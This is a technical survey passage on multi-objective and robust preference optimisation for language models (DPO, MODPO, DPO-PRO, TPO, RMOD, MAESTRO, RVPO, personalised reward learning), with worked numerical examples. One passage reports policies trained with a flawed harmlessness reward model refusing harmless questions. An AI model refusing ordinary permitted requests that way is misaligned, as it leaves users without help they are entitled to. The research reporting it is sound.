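Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the KL-penalised optimum gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x),

so every policy is optimal for some reward, and a developer can calculate that reward, up to a constant, from the policy's own probabilities. DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, where Z(x) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. The developer then minimises −log σ(M), where

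M = β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]

is the policy's lead for the preferred response. The policy doubles as the reward model, so there is no separate score to put an error bar on.

A developer can still estimate reward uncertainty by training several policies. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains them with a DPO-style loss, calculates the reward each policy implies, and keeps the lowest reward. The method first subtracts each policy's average implied reward on other responses to the same prompt, which removes the arbitrary constant in that policy's rewards.

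### The MODPO loss

Multi-objective DPO (MODPO), the method of Zhou and colleagues, still needs reward models for all the objectives but one. The developer fits these first, then trains the policy on preference pairs for the remaining objective, k. The loss for each pair is

−log σ( M/w_k − (1/w_k) · Σ wᵢ[r̂ᵢ(x, y_w) − r̂ᵢ(x, y_l)] ),

where the sum runs over the other objectives. To derive it, start from the weighted sum of all the rewards, which the policy's probabilities represent. Subtracting the other objectives' share and dividing by w_k leaves the reward for objective k, and differences in that reward should predict the labels. The subtracted term is called the margin. The reward models in it stay fixed while the policy trains, and their scores enter as if they were exact.

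Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.2 and harmlessness 0.8, and the policy trains on helpfulness pairs. Labellers prefer response A to response B for helpfulness 69% of the time, but the harmlessness model scores A 0.6 lower than B, so the expression inside σ is 5M + 2.4. This expression should settle at 0.8, because σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69, which makes M equal to −0.32. The policy therefore moves towards B, which agrees with the weighted sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness differences, 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.32.

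If A's true harmlessness is 0.2 instead of 0.6, the harmlessness lead is wrong by 0.4 and the expression inside σ is wrong by 1.6. The loss multiplies an error in another objective's lead by that objective's weight divided by w_k, a ratio of 4 here.

M has a coefficient of 5 in the same expression, so an error of 1.6 shifts the best M by only 0.32, which is 0.8 × 0.4. The finished policy therefore doesn't have the fourfold error, and multi-objective RLHF would produce the same 0.32 error with the same harmlessness model. The amplification matters mainly before training converges, because a pair's influence on each update depends on the expression inside σ. If the correct value is 0, a shift of 1.6 changes the pair's influence from 0.50 to 0.17 or 0.83, depending on the direction. If training stops early, the policy may have learned too much from some pairs and too little from others.

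Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO with helpfulness weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, but they didn't vary the quality of the margin model. In one test, two existing reward models were used both to relabel the data and to grade the results. MODPO's trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness were at least as good as those of multi-objective RLHF, and each policy took 4.0 GPU hours to train, compared with 13.8 for multi-objective RLHF. In a second test, on long answers to questions, the learned reward models were also used as graders, so the evaluation couldn't show whether their errors had made the policy worse.

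Later results also favour training on pairs. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared several methods on helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness:

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| PPO on an equally weighted sum | 0.676 | 0.292 | 0.146 |
| MODPO | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 |
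| Multi-action-head DPO | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 |

PPO on the weighted sum improved helpfulness but worsened the other two objectives, while both DPO methods improved all three. The comparison doesn't show whether errors in the rewards caused the declines under PPO.

### DPO-PRO: uncertain preference probabilities

Without a separate score, researchers have mostly placed the uncertainty in the labels or in the dataset. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) place it in the probability that labellers prefer one response to the other. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate q of this probability and allows any p that satisfies

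(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q).

An adversary chooses the p in this set that maximises the loss, moving probability away from the response the policy favours. The resulting loss is the ordinary DPO loss at q plus |M|√(ρq(1 − q)), with the multiplier on |M| capped so that p stays between 0 and 1. The penalty discourages large values of |M|, especially when opinion is nearly evenly divided.

The estimate q can come from several people's votes, repeated queries to an AI judge, or a reward model's scores. Many datasets have only one judgement per pair, so q is 0 or 1, the penalty vanishes and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. DPO-PRO therefore treats a single judgement as certain, although epistemic uncertainty is greatest when there is only one. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing a q of 1 with 1 − ε if the developer wants some protection in this case.

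The width √(ρq(1 − q)) equals one standard error for 1/ρ independent judgements, so ρ = 0.1 corresponds to ten judgements and ρ = 0.005 to 200. Kim and colleagues use one value of ρ for all pairs, but a developer could set it separately for each pair to reflect how many people had judged it.

Other methods adapt more to the data. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) also trains against the worst plausible preference distribution, but uses conformal prediction to set the width of the uncertainty set from data. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) learn a noise scale for each prompt and divide the policy's margin between the preferred and rejected responses by it. This accounts for aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty.

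Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback after mixing each preference probability with its reverse. A reward model then measured how often the policy's responses beat the preferred responses in the dataset:

| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| DrDPO, an earlier robust method | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
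| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

The paper states that DPO-PRO beats the other methods on these measures at every noise level, but its figures contradict this at 30% noise. The advantage at 60% noise is also hard to interpret, because when most labels are flipped, the data favours the wrong response on average, so any method that learns less from the data should do better.

In a second task, language models wrote reward functions for allocating health workers' phone calls. With 30% of the preference labels flipped, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons against the functions in the training data, and DPO won 45.0%. With no labels flipped, DPO-PRO won only 35.3% and DPO won 55.0%. Protecting against noise can apparently hurt performance when there is no noise, but it is odd that DPO-PRO did so much better with worse data.

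### Wasserstein and KL robust DPO: an uncertain dataset

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) allows for the possibility that the whole dataset is unrepresentative. Its uncertainty set contains every joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels within a chosen distance of the training data. Training minimises the policy's DPO loss under whichever of these distributions makes it highest.

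KLDPO measures the distance by KL divergence, so the adversary can only change how much each training pair counts. In practice, each pair gets a weight proportional to exp(loss/τ), where a smaller τ gives more weight to pairs with high losses. If the policy gives the observed label a probability of 55% in one pair and 45% in another, the second pair counts 7.4 times as much at τ = 0.1. This weighting helps when high-loss pairs represent a neglected group of users. But mislabelled pairs also tend to have high losses, so KLDPO can give more influence to the labels most likely to be wrong.

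WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the adversary has to move the data. Solving this exactly is impractical, so WDPO adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

DPO loss + ρ · √(average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input).

Text consists of discrete tokens, so the practical version takes the gradient with respect to their embeddings. It therefore penalises a policy whose loss would change sharply if the wording changed slightly, but does not account for flipped labels. The gradient contains a factor of σ(−M), which is 0.50 when M is 0 and 0.05 when M is 3, so the penalty has little effect on pairs that the policy already ranks confidently.

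This protection comes with a weaker statistical guarantee. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in both methods' estimated parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, while the rate for ordinary DPO is n^(−1/2). Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons for the robust methods, but four times as many for ordinary DPO. They consider it an open question whether the robust methods can achieve a better rate.

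### TPO: a limit on confidence

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) uses a separate uncertainty set for each of three kinds of change. The shares of groups in the data can change by a limited amount, which leads to worst-case weights on the groups. The prompts' embeddings can move a limited distance, and up to a fraction ρ of the probability on each label can switch to the other response. At each step, TPO perturbs the prompts, gives more weight to groups with high losses and updates the policy.

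The label part has an exact solution:

log(1 + exp(−M)) + ρ · max(M, 0).

For a single labelled pair, the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as M grows. The loss with ρ is instead lowest at M = log((1 − ρ)/ρ) for any ρ below one half, which gives the policy a finite target. With ρ = 0.05, the target is 2.94, which corresponds to a preference probability of 95%. When M is positive, the formula is the same as ordinary DPO with the label 1 replaced by 1 − ρ. Every pair in a group has the same target, whether its label came from one person's hurried judgement or from 200 people who all agreed.

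The losses have quite different effects on confident labels. Suppose many people compare the same two responses and the policy can fit that pair independently of the others. Minimising each loss gives these leads:

| Labellers who agree | DPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | KLDPO, τ = 1 | TPO, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.42 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.14 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
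| 100% | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.94 |

DPO-PRO ignores any preference with less than about 65% agreement. Its penalty shrinks as agreement grows, but at 99% it still reduces the preferred response's lead by almost a third. KLDPO multiplies every lead by τ/(1 + τ), so at τ = 0.1 only an eleventh would remain. Only TPO limits the lead when everyone agrees or when only one person has judged the pair.

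Jian and Yang tested TPO on an emotion dataset, changing the groups, the prompts, the preferences or all three. They trained policies on preferences from one reward function and simulated a change in preferences by mixing in another. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, average accuracy after this change was 82.9% for DPO, 83.3% for TPO's label part alone, 85.0% for its prompt part alone and 85.4% for the full method. Most of the gain therefore came from perturbing prompts, even though the change was in the preferences.

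The same experiments provide an independent test of WDPO, measuring average and worst-group accuracy in five settings. WDPO beat DPO on nine of the ten measures with Qwen2.5-0.5B but lost on nine of the ten with Llama-3.2-1B.

Jian and Yang also flipped some of the training labels and tested on correct ones, which is closer to testing for reward error. rDPO, a method designed for random label flips, did best when they flipped pairs at random, but TPO did best at the higher flip rates when they flipped the pairs with the clearest preferences. These tests used one overall preference, so they don't show how wrong labels for one objective would affect the others.

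### Training on an equal mix and testing on others

Xu and colleagues also tested their methods with several objectives. They generated two responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt with Llama-3.2-1B and scored them with ArmoRM, which outputs a separate score for each of 19 objectives. The preferred response was the one with the higher score on an equal mix of two objectives. After four passes through the data, they evaluated each policy on αr₁ + (1 − α)r₂, with α set to 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. They present the scores as graphs and describe the results as follows:

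| Objectives | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Honesty and complexity | WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO, most clearly when the evaluation moved towards either objective alone |
| Helpfulness and coherence | WDPO was particularly robust at both penalty strengths tested |
| Truthfulness and complexity | WDPO and KLDPO were both notably more robust than DPO |

The seven mixes give only two separate measurements per policy, because a policy's average score is linear in α and its averages on the two objectives determine the other five points. For honesty and complexity, the robust policies scored higher at both ends, so they must also have scored higher at the equal mix used in training. Being better on both objectives is useful, but it doesn't show that the policies sacrificed performance on the expected trade-off to protect against a different one.

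A GPT-2 experiment by Xu and colleagues gives clearer evidence about a shifted trade-off. They trained the model on a mix of fear and anger that strongly favoured fear, then shifted the evaluation towards anger. DPO did best near its training mix and got worse as the evaluation moved away from it, while WDPO and KLDPO remained stable.

Neither experiment tests reward error. ArmoRM both produced the labels and graded the results, so if it overrates the honesty of confident answers, a policy that learns to sound confident receives a higher grade. Every response also had a score for both objectives, so neither objective was measured less well. To test the effect of reward error, a researcher could give one objective far fewer comparisons, or corrupt its labels, and then grade the policies with more reliable judgements.

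### Adding reward uncertainty to multi-objective DPO

A limited search found no multi-objective version of DPO that explicitly represents uncertainty in its reward models. *TUR-DPO* (2026) comes closest. It calculates

a · (semantic score) + (1 − a) · (structural score) − λ · (uncertainty)

for each response and adds the difference between the two responses' totals to the DPO margin. The penalty applies after the scores have been combined, but it measures how fragile the response's explanation is, which is different from error in either score. MOPO, which *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) also presents, trains on pairs for several objectives, but its minimums for the secondary objectives are thresholds that the developer tunes, not estimates of reward uncertainty.

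Combining MODPO with one of the robust losses would protect only the objective whose pairs the policy trains on. If the robust loss is lowest when the expression inside σ equals z, the policy's lead is

M = w_k z + Σ wᵢ[r̂ᵢ(x, y_w) − r̂ᵢ(x, y_l)].

Robustness changes z, but an error in another objective's reward model affects M exactly as before.

The developer could instead penalise the rewards in the margin. Zhou and colleagues' proof holds for any fixed function of the prompt and response there, so the developer can use a pessimistic score without changing the method. Suppose the weights are equal, β = 0.1, and the five-member ensemble from earlier scores A's harmlessness at 0.6 with a variance of 0.085. The penalty on the weighted harmlessness score is 0.5² × 0.085/(2 × 0.1), or about 0.11, which lowers A's combined reward from 1.30 to 1.19, just below B's 1.20 if B's scores are exact.

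However, that calculation leaves out the uncertainty in helpfulness and the correlation between errors on helpfulness and harmlessness. In the earlier example, the ensemble's errors on the two objectives largely cancelled. With the full covariance matrix, the penalty is only 0.03 and A stays ahead at 1.27. MODPO can't supply this matrix, because it never produces a separate helpfulness score.

Training several complete MODPO policies would avoid the problem. Each policy would need its own harmlessness model and its own random resample of the data, with the same resampled pairs used for both objectives. Each policy's implied reward is then a weighted sum, so the variance across policies includes any cancellation between the two objectives' errors. Zhou and colleagues report 4.0 GPU hours per policy, so an ensemble of five would take 20 GPU hours for each set of weights, plus the time to train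 the harmlessness models. One ordinary multi-objective RLHF policy takes 13.8 GPU hours.

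## Unknown weights, as distinct from unknown rewards

An ensemble of MODPO policies can represent uncertainty about how harmless response A is, but each policy still needs a set of weights, and the developer may not know those either. These two uncertainties are easy to confuse because both make the weighted sum uncertain. More careful labelling could settle whether A's harmlessness score of 0.6 is correct, but not how much harmlessness should count for the person asking.

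Suppose all the scores are exact, half the users care only about helpfulness and the other half care only about harmlessness. The developer could use average weights, guard against the worst weights, or find out who is asking:

| Approach | Helpfulness user gets | Harmlessness user gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weights: always A | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Worst-case weights: always B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
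| Each user's own weights: A or B | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

A risk-neutral developer who can't tell users apart should use the average weights, by the certainty-equivalence argument. Using worst-case weights instead lowers the average result by 0.1 but protects the users who would otherwise do worst.

None of these approaches corrects a wrong score. If B's true harmlessness is 0.5 instead of 1.2, then A is better on both objectives and should be chosen whatever the weights are. But the second and third approaches would still give B to users who prioritize harmlessness. The tests of robust DPO on shifted mixes of objectives had the same limit, because they changed the weights but not the scores.

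### Robust multi-objective decoding

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, guard against the worst weights while the model is generating a response. Their method, RMOD, builds the response in blocks of tokens. Let Vᵢ(π) be the average final score on objective i if policy π chooses the next block and the reference model writes the rest. The developer solves

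max over π, min over w of { w₁V₁(π) + … + w_m V_m(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }.

Optimising for the worst-case weights is a game between the developer, who picks the policy, and an adversary, who picks the weights. For a fixed policy, the adversary puts all the weight on the objective with the lowest value, since a weighted average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. The developer therefore maximises the lowest value minus the KL penalty.

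The expression is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, so the minimax theorem allows the developer to swap the order and choose the weights first. For given weights, the best policy is the usual KL-penalised optimum, and the expression then equals β log Z(w). What remains is to choose the weights that minimise

log E[exp((w₁V₁(z) + … + w_m V_m(z))/β)],

where the average is over blocks z that the reference model might produce. This function is convex, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck at a false minimum, and it has only one unknown per objective. Its slope in the direction of wᵢ is proportional to the policy's average value on objective i. At the solution, every objective with a positive weight therefore has the same average value, and any objective with zero weight does at least as well.

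The practical algorithm approximates this solution. In its main setting it repeats four steps:

1. Sample 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each from the reference model.
2. Estimate each block's value on every objective, using a small network trained to predict the final scores.
3. Starting from equal weights, repeatedly shift weight away from the objectives with high values.
4. Keep the block with the highest weighted value and continue from there.

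The weights can change as the response grows. In one example, they moved back and forth between safety and instruction-following.

Son and colleagues report that a small β concentrates the weights on the worst objective and a large β leaves them nearly equal. In the exact solution, however, a very large β puts all the weight on whichever objective the reference model does worst on, because the policy can hardly move. The reported pattern probably comes from the third step, which starts from equal weights and makes a limited number of updates, each smaller when β is larger. In practice, RMOD uses weights somewhere between equal and worst-case.

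### What the RMOD tests found

The tests used the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the reference model. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, the lower of the two rewards averaged 1.27 with RMOD and 1.12 with the same decoding method at equal weights. In another test, the model commented on situations, and up to 10 reward scores measured how far each comment supported values such as autonomy, compassion and the right to life. RMOD's lowest score was higher than that of equal weights throughout, though both fell as objectives were added. In both tests, the scores came from the reward models that RMOD's value estimates were trained to predict.

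GPT-4o provided a more independent check on the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. It scored each response separately for the two qualities, and a method won a prompt if its lower score beat the reference model's lower score:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1% |
| Model fine-tuned on RMOD's responses | 57.9% |
| Same decoding, equal weights | 57.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, equal weights | 54.6% |
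| DPO, equal weights | 52.8% |

RMOD's 1.5-point lead over equal weights amounts to about 15 of the 1,024 prompts. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so if the two results were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 2.2 points, well above the lead itself. Using the same prompts for both methods makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Even so, the lead would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if the two methods had different outcomes on fewer than about 6% of the prompts, which is unlikely because they write different responses. This test therefore doesn't show that worst-case weights beat equal ones.

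The fine-tuned model may be the more useful result. It learned from RMOD's responses to 16,000 prompts and needed only one sample per prompt, taking 0.32 seconds per 100 tokens instead of RMOD's 3.28. Its win rate was statistically indistinguishable from RMOD's.

### Training on the weights a policy serves worst

RMOD suits a system that has no information about its users' weights. If users can state their weights, the developer instead needs a single model that responds well to every weighting they might request. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) address this problem in *Which Preferences to Train On?* with a method called MAESTRO. (They are not the Lee, Sun and Liu who modelled labellers' characteristics.) MAESTRO writes the weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and trains the model on the corresponding weighted sum.

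The developer must choose which weights to use in training. Earlier methods draw them from a fixed distribution, usually a Dirichlet, which assigns probabilities to lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. Its parameters α₁, …, α_m determine which weights are drawn most often. With two objectives, parameters of (1, 1) make every split equally likely, (5, 5) favours even splits and (0.5, 0.5) favours extreme ones. Lee and colleagues found that even splits worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but that extreme ones were better for humour and helpfulness.

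MAESTRO adjusts the distribution during training. At each round it samples eight prompts with weights from the current distribution and scores the model's responses. It then changes the parameters so that weights which led to low scores become more likely, and trains the model on 64 prompts with weights drawn from the new distribution. The goal is

max over the model, min over α of E[w · r],

where w comes from the Dirichlet distribution with parameters α. The adversary has to choose a distribution because the single worst set of weights could jump abruptly from one round to the next, and the model would practise on nothing else.

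Lee and colleagues trained Llama 2 with seven billion parameters and tested it at 11 settings of the weights, repeating the training with five random seeds. This table gives the weighted reward at the worst-served setting and the average over all 11, with the best result among four competing methods in brackets:

| Objectives | Worst-served setting | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 0.760 (0.407) | 1.320 (1.124) |
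| Humour and helpfulness | 1.084 (0.665) | 1.505 (1.232) |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | −0.282 (−0.184) | 0.604 (0.670) |

MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 101.94 for training a separate model at each setting. It was not the best method on summaries, where the two reward models scored responses almost independently and there was little trade-off to learn.

The gains on the first two pairs don't all come from the adversary, because the competing methods also differ in how they build the model. A fairer comparison kept everything else the same and replaced the adversary with three fixed distributions. The adversary's advantage was modest on the harmlessness and helpfulness pair, and larger on the humour and helpfulness pair.

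### When the lowest score is wrong

RMOD and MAESTRO both treat the learned scores as exact. Errors in those scores can distort worst-case weights in ways that they wouldn't distort fixed weights.

Suppose a developer maximises the lower of two average scores, with no KL penalty, and the policy can mix responses A and B. Changing only the zero point or scale of the harmlessness scores gives:

| Harmlessness scores | A's scores | B's scores | Share of A, equal weights | Share of A, worst-case weights |
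|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 2.0, 0.6 | 1.2, 1.2 | 100% | 0% |
| Raised by 1 | 2.0, 1.6 | 1.2, 2.2 | 100% | 71% |
| Multiplied by five | 2.0, 3.0 | 1.2, 6.0 | 0% | 100% |

Adding a constant to every harmlessness score affects which objective is lowest, but not the choice at equal weights. If the harmlessness scores in the second row are at the right level, a model that scores everything 1 too low makes the policy stop choosing A entirely. The adversary moves its weight to harmlessness because of the model's error, although the responses are no more harmful than before.

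If an objective's positive scores are scaled too large, the objective gains influence in a weighted sum but loses it under worst-case weights, because it is then rarely the lowest-scoring objective. Worst-case weights therefore favor a harmlessness model with an unusually small scale and may give no weight to one with a large scale. The zero point of each score is also arbitrary, so "the worst objective" is undefined until the developer chooses a reference for each score.

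Both teams correct part of this problem. In their five-objective UltraFeedback tests, Son and colleagues subtracted each reward's average from its scores and divided by the standard deviation. MAESTRO's adversary uses a smoothed version of each score's rank within the batch. These ranks average 0.5 on every objective and don't change when a constant is added to all the scores, so the adversary wouldn't put more weight on harmlessness just because its reward model scored every response low. The policy still trains on the weighted sum of raw scores, so their scale still matters there.

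Rescaling can't fix a reward model that ranks responses wrongly. Lee and colleagues found that their harmlessness model gave high scores for refusing harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second harmlessness model, kept out of training, penalised the same refusals. MAESTRO still ranked first when they regraded the responses with held-out reward models. But the refusals appeared under every method they trained on those prompts, so choosing the weights adversarially didn't prevent them.

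Son and colleagues apparently used the same harmlessness model, and one side experiment suggests what can go wrong. They sampled 16 whole responses to each prompt, chose one using the reward models, and had GPT-4o judge the result as before. Choosing the response whose lower score was highest gave a win rate of 52.6%, compared with 57.0% for choosing by the equally weighted sum and 58.5% for choosing by helpfulness alone. Trying to protect the worse objective therefore protected it less well than ignoring harmlessness altogether, by almost three standard errors. Son and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation of the harmlessness model. RMOD avoided the drop, perhaps because its weights are only partly worst-case.

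A developer who is unsure of both the weights and the scores could subtract a confidence margin from each score before solving for the weights, which amounts to egalitarian welfare with confidence sets. RMOD and MAESTRO do not subtract this margin, so they treat a harmlessness score based on ten comparisons the same as one based on ten thousand.

### RVPO: variation across objectives

A method can contain a variance penalty and still have nothing to do with uncertainty. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, want to stop a high score on one objective from hiding a failure on another. Like GDPO, their method first standardises each reward within a group of responses, giving Z₁, …, Z_m. GDPO then averages these values. RVPO replaces the average with a soft minimum:

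−(1/k) log[(exp(−kZ₁) + … + exp(−kZ_m))/m].

This is the formula for the entropic effective reward, with k in place of 1/β. It again acts roughly as a variance penalty, and increasing k moves the result from the average towards the lowest score.

The entropic reward averages over plausible values of one reward, so its penalty measures how unsure the developer is about that reward, while RVPO averages over objectives, so its penalty measures how uneven a response's scores are across them.

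Each penalty can be positive when the other is zero. Suppose A's standardised scores are 2.0 and 0.6, both known exactly. At k = 1, RVPO lowers A from 1.30 to 1.07, below B's 1.20, although there is no uncertainty to penalise. If a response instead scores 1.0 on both objectives, but each score could easily be wrong by 1, RVPO applies no penalty and gives it 1.0.

Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on medical questions. GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer met each of 5 to 17 criteria, and every criterion served as a separate reward. They then tested the models on the 5,000 questions of HealthBench, a medical benchmark. With 14 billion parameters and five training runs per method, the mean scores and standard deviations were:

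| Method | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.207 ± 0.032 | 0.042 ± 0.084 |
| One overall score from the judge | 0.242 ± 0.011 | 0.143 ± 0.117 |
| Lowest standardised reward | 0.243 ± 0.005 | 0.157 ± 0.077 |
| RVPO | 0.254 ± 0.017 | 0.217 ± 0.044 |

At the best checkpoint, RVPO leads GDPO by 0.047, nearly three standard errors, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. But GDPO was the weakest method at this size, and RVPO's lead over using a single overall score is only 0.012, which chance could easily produce. Choosing each run's best checkpoint by its HealthBench score also inflates every number in that column. The final checkpoints don't have this problem, and RVPO's lead over GDPO is much larger there. The results suggest that discouraging uneven answers keeps training from deteriorating, but they provide no evidence about handling unreliable rewards.

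Montero and colleagues did test unreliable rewards in a separate experiment on a three-billion-parameter model. They took the criterion that the model usually did worst on and flipped half of the judge's verdicts on it at random, which made them pure noise. The criterion's share of the total weight rose from 0.92 to 2.10 times an equal share under the hard minimum, and from 1.01 to 1.19 times under RVPO. This probably happened because the random verdicts gave many responses a low score on that criterion, so it was more often the lowest.

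The noise had no detectable effect on HealthBench scores, which changed by less than 0.01. However, the errors were independent across responses, so the policy had no pattern to exploit. A judge with a consistent bias, such as favouring long answers, might do more damage. Montero and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a weak policy from a noisy reward.

### Inferring a user's weights from a few answers

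In the first table of this section, learning each user's weights gave an average of 1.6, compared with 1.3 for using the average weights. Ordinary RLHF fits one reward to everybody's choices, so it does not learn each user's weights.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe each user by a hidden list of numbers z. An encoder network reads a few of the user's past choices and outputs a normal distribution over z. The reward model then takes z as an extra input, so the same response can receive different scores for different users. Training maximises

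E[log-probability of the user's choices given z] − KL(distribution over z ‖ prior).

The first term favors a description of the user that explains their choices. The second keeps the distribution close to a standard prior unless the choices justify moving it, so the estimate for a user who has made few choices should remain uncertain.

To test this on language, Poddar and colleagues simulated users who each judged responses by a single attribute. With two users, for example, one considered only helpfulness and the other only honesty. Here z has the same role as the weights. They measured how often each reward model predicted a user's choice:

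| Model and users | One reward for everybody | Variational preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, two users | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, four users | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, two users | 47.2% | 76.4% |

The scores in the middle column are low largely because of how the data was designed. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all the users agreed, so with two users, any prediction that ignores who is choosing is right for one and wrong for the other. The more informative last column shows that 2 to 8 answers were often enough to identify which kind of user was choosing. Real users have intermediate weights, which are harder to infer than which of two extremes a user holds. The language experiments tested only the reward model and didn't train a policy on it.

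Inferring z creates another problem of scale. Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards had very different scales for different values of z, which made it difficult to train one policy for all users. They replaced each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer the response to others in the data. These probabilities lie between 0 and 1 but, like other comparison-based scores, don't measure how much a preference matters to the user.

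### Choosing the most informative question

Some questions reveal much more about a user than others. Suppose the system knows that a user is equally likely to consider only helpfulness or only harmlessness, and asks them to choose between responses A and B. A user who considers only helpfulness picks A 69% of the time, and one who considers only harmlessness picks it 35% of the time, so either answer is weak evidence. On average, it takes about 13 such answers to become 95% sure of the user's type.

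A question helps identify a user's type only if the two types tend to answer it differently. Suppose the system offers two responses, one scoring 3 points higher on helpfulness and the other 3 points higher on harmlessness. Helpfulness users pick the more helpful one 95% of the time and harmlessness users pick it 5% of the time, so a single answer identifies the user's type with 95% confidence.

Information theory measures these differences in bits. The information in an answer is the uncertainty about what the user will say, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the system already knew their type. This is 0.08 bits for the first question and 0.72 for the second, out of a possible 1. Poddar and colleagues choose the set of questions whose answers give the most information about z. In simulated robot tasks, this method reached the same performance with half as many questions. They suggest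 it could transfer to language models, but didn't test it there.

### Separate scores and separate weights

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) learns several shared base reward functions and represents each user's reward as a weighted sum of them. For a new user, the system only has to estimate one weight per base function. It asks a random question first, re-estimates the weights after each answer, and chooses each later question based on how uncertain it is about the user's preference.

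Once the base scores are fixed, this is the Bradley-Terry model with the weights as the unknown parameters. The log-odds that user u prefers y₁ to y₂ are

w_u · [r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)].

Learning the weights this way corrects for differences in the scale of the reward models' scores, which hand-picked weights don't do automatically. If the harmlessness model's scores were five times as large, its estimated weight would be a fifth as large, and the predicted choices wouldn't change.

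Random errors in the scores are more troublesome, because the estimate treats the scores as exact. Suppose a user gives helpfulness and harmlessness equal weight, the helpfulness scores are accurate, and half the variation in the harmlessness score differences is noise. If the differences and errors are independent, the harmlessness weight is estimated at roughly half its proper size, an effect statisticians call attenuation. After rescaling to sum to one, the weights are about 0.67 and 0.33, as if the user valued helpfulness twice as much. Noise can therefore shift learned weights away from a badly measured objective, whereas in Montero and colleagues' experiment it shifted the worst-case weights towards such an objective.

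The smaller weight is appropriate for predicting the same user's choices from the same noisy scores, since it shrinks an unreliable signal. But it understates how much the user values harmlessness. If the developer later installs a better harmlessness model and keeps the old weights, the system will give harmlessness too little influence.

A few methods also treat the weights as uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier factorisation methods for estimating each user's weights without using patterns shared across users, and for recording only a single best guess. It proposes a variational method that represents the uncertainty in the weights.

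By certainty equivalence, the system may need only the average weights to choose the next response, but it needs their distribution to decide whether to ask a question first. A user who has consistently given both objectives equal weight and a new user who might care about only one of them can both have average weights of 0.5. Asking the first user about their weights is pointless, but asking the new user the question with the 3-point differences would raise the expected reward of the choice between A and B from 1.30 to 1.57.

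## Objectives hidden inside a single preference dataset

A developer needs to know which judgements came from a user to learn that user's weights, and which criterion each labeller applied to train separate reward models. Many datasets record neither. If a developer pools helpfulness and harmlessness judgements without labelling them, the conflict between the objectives appears as disagreement about a single reward. Some labellers prefer the full answer to a hazardous question, others prefer the guarded one, and the developer can't tell why from the data.

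In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call any such unrecorded factor "hidden context". They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from customer feedback. Most customers are well-off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the grants out, which benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms poorer students.

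### Ordinary preference learning as a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to pooled judgements ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. Here, a response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen judgement favours it over a randomly chosen alternative.

The proof looks at the point where the training loss is lowest. There, no change to a single response's score can reduce the loss, which requires

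average over alternatives z of σ(r̂(y) − r̂(z)) = Borda count of y.

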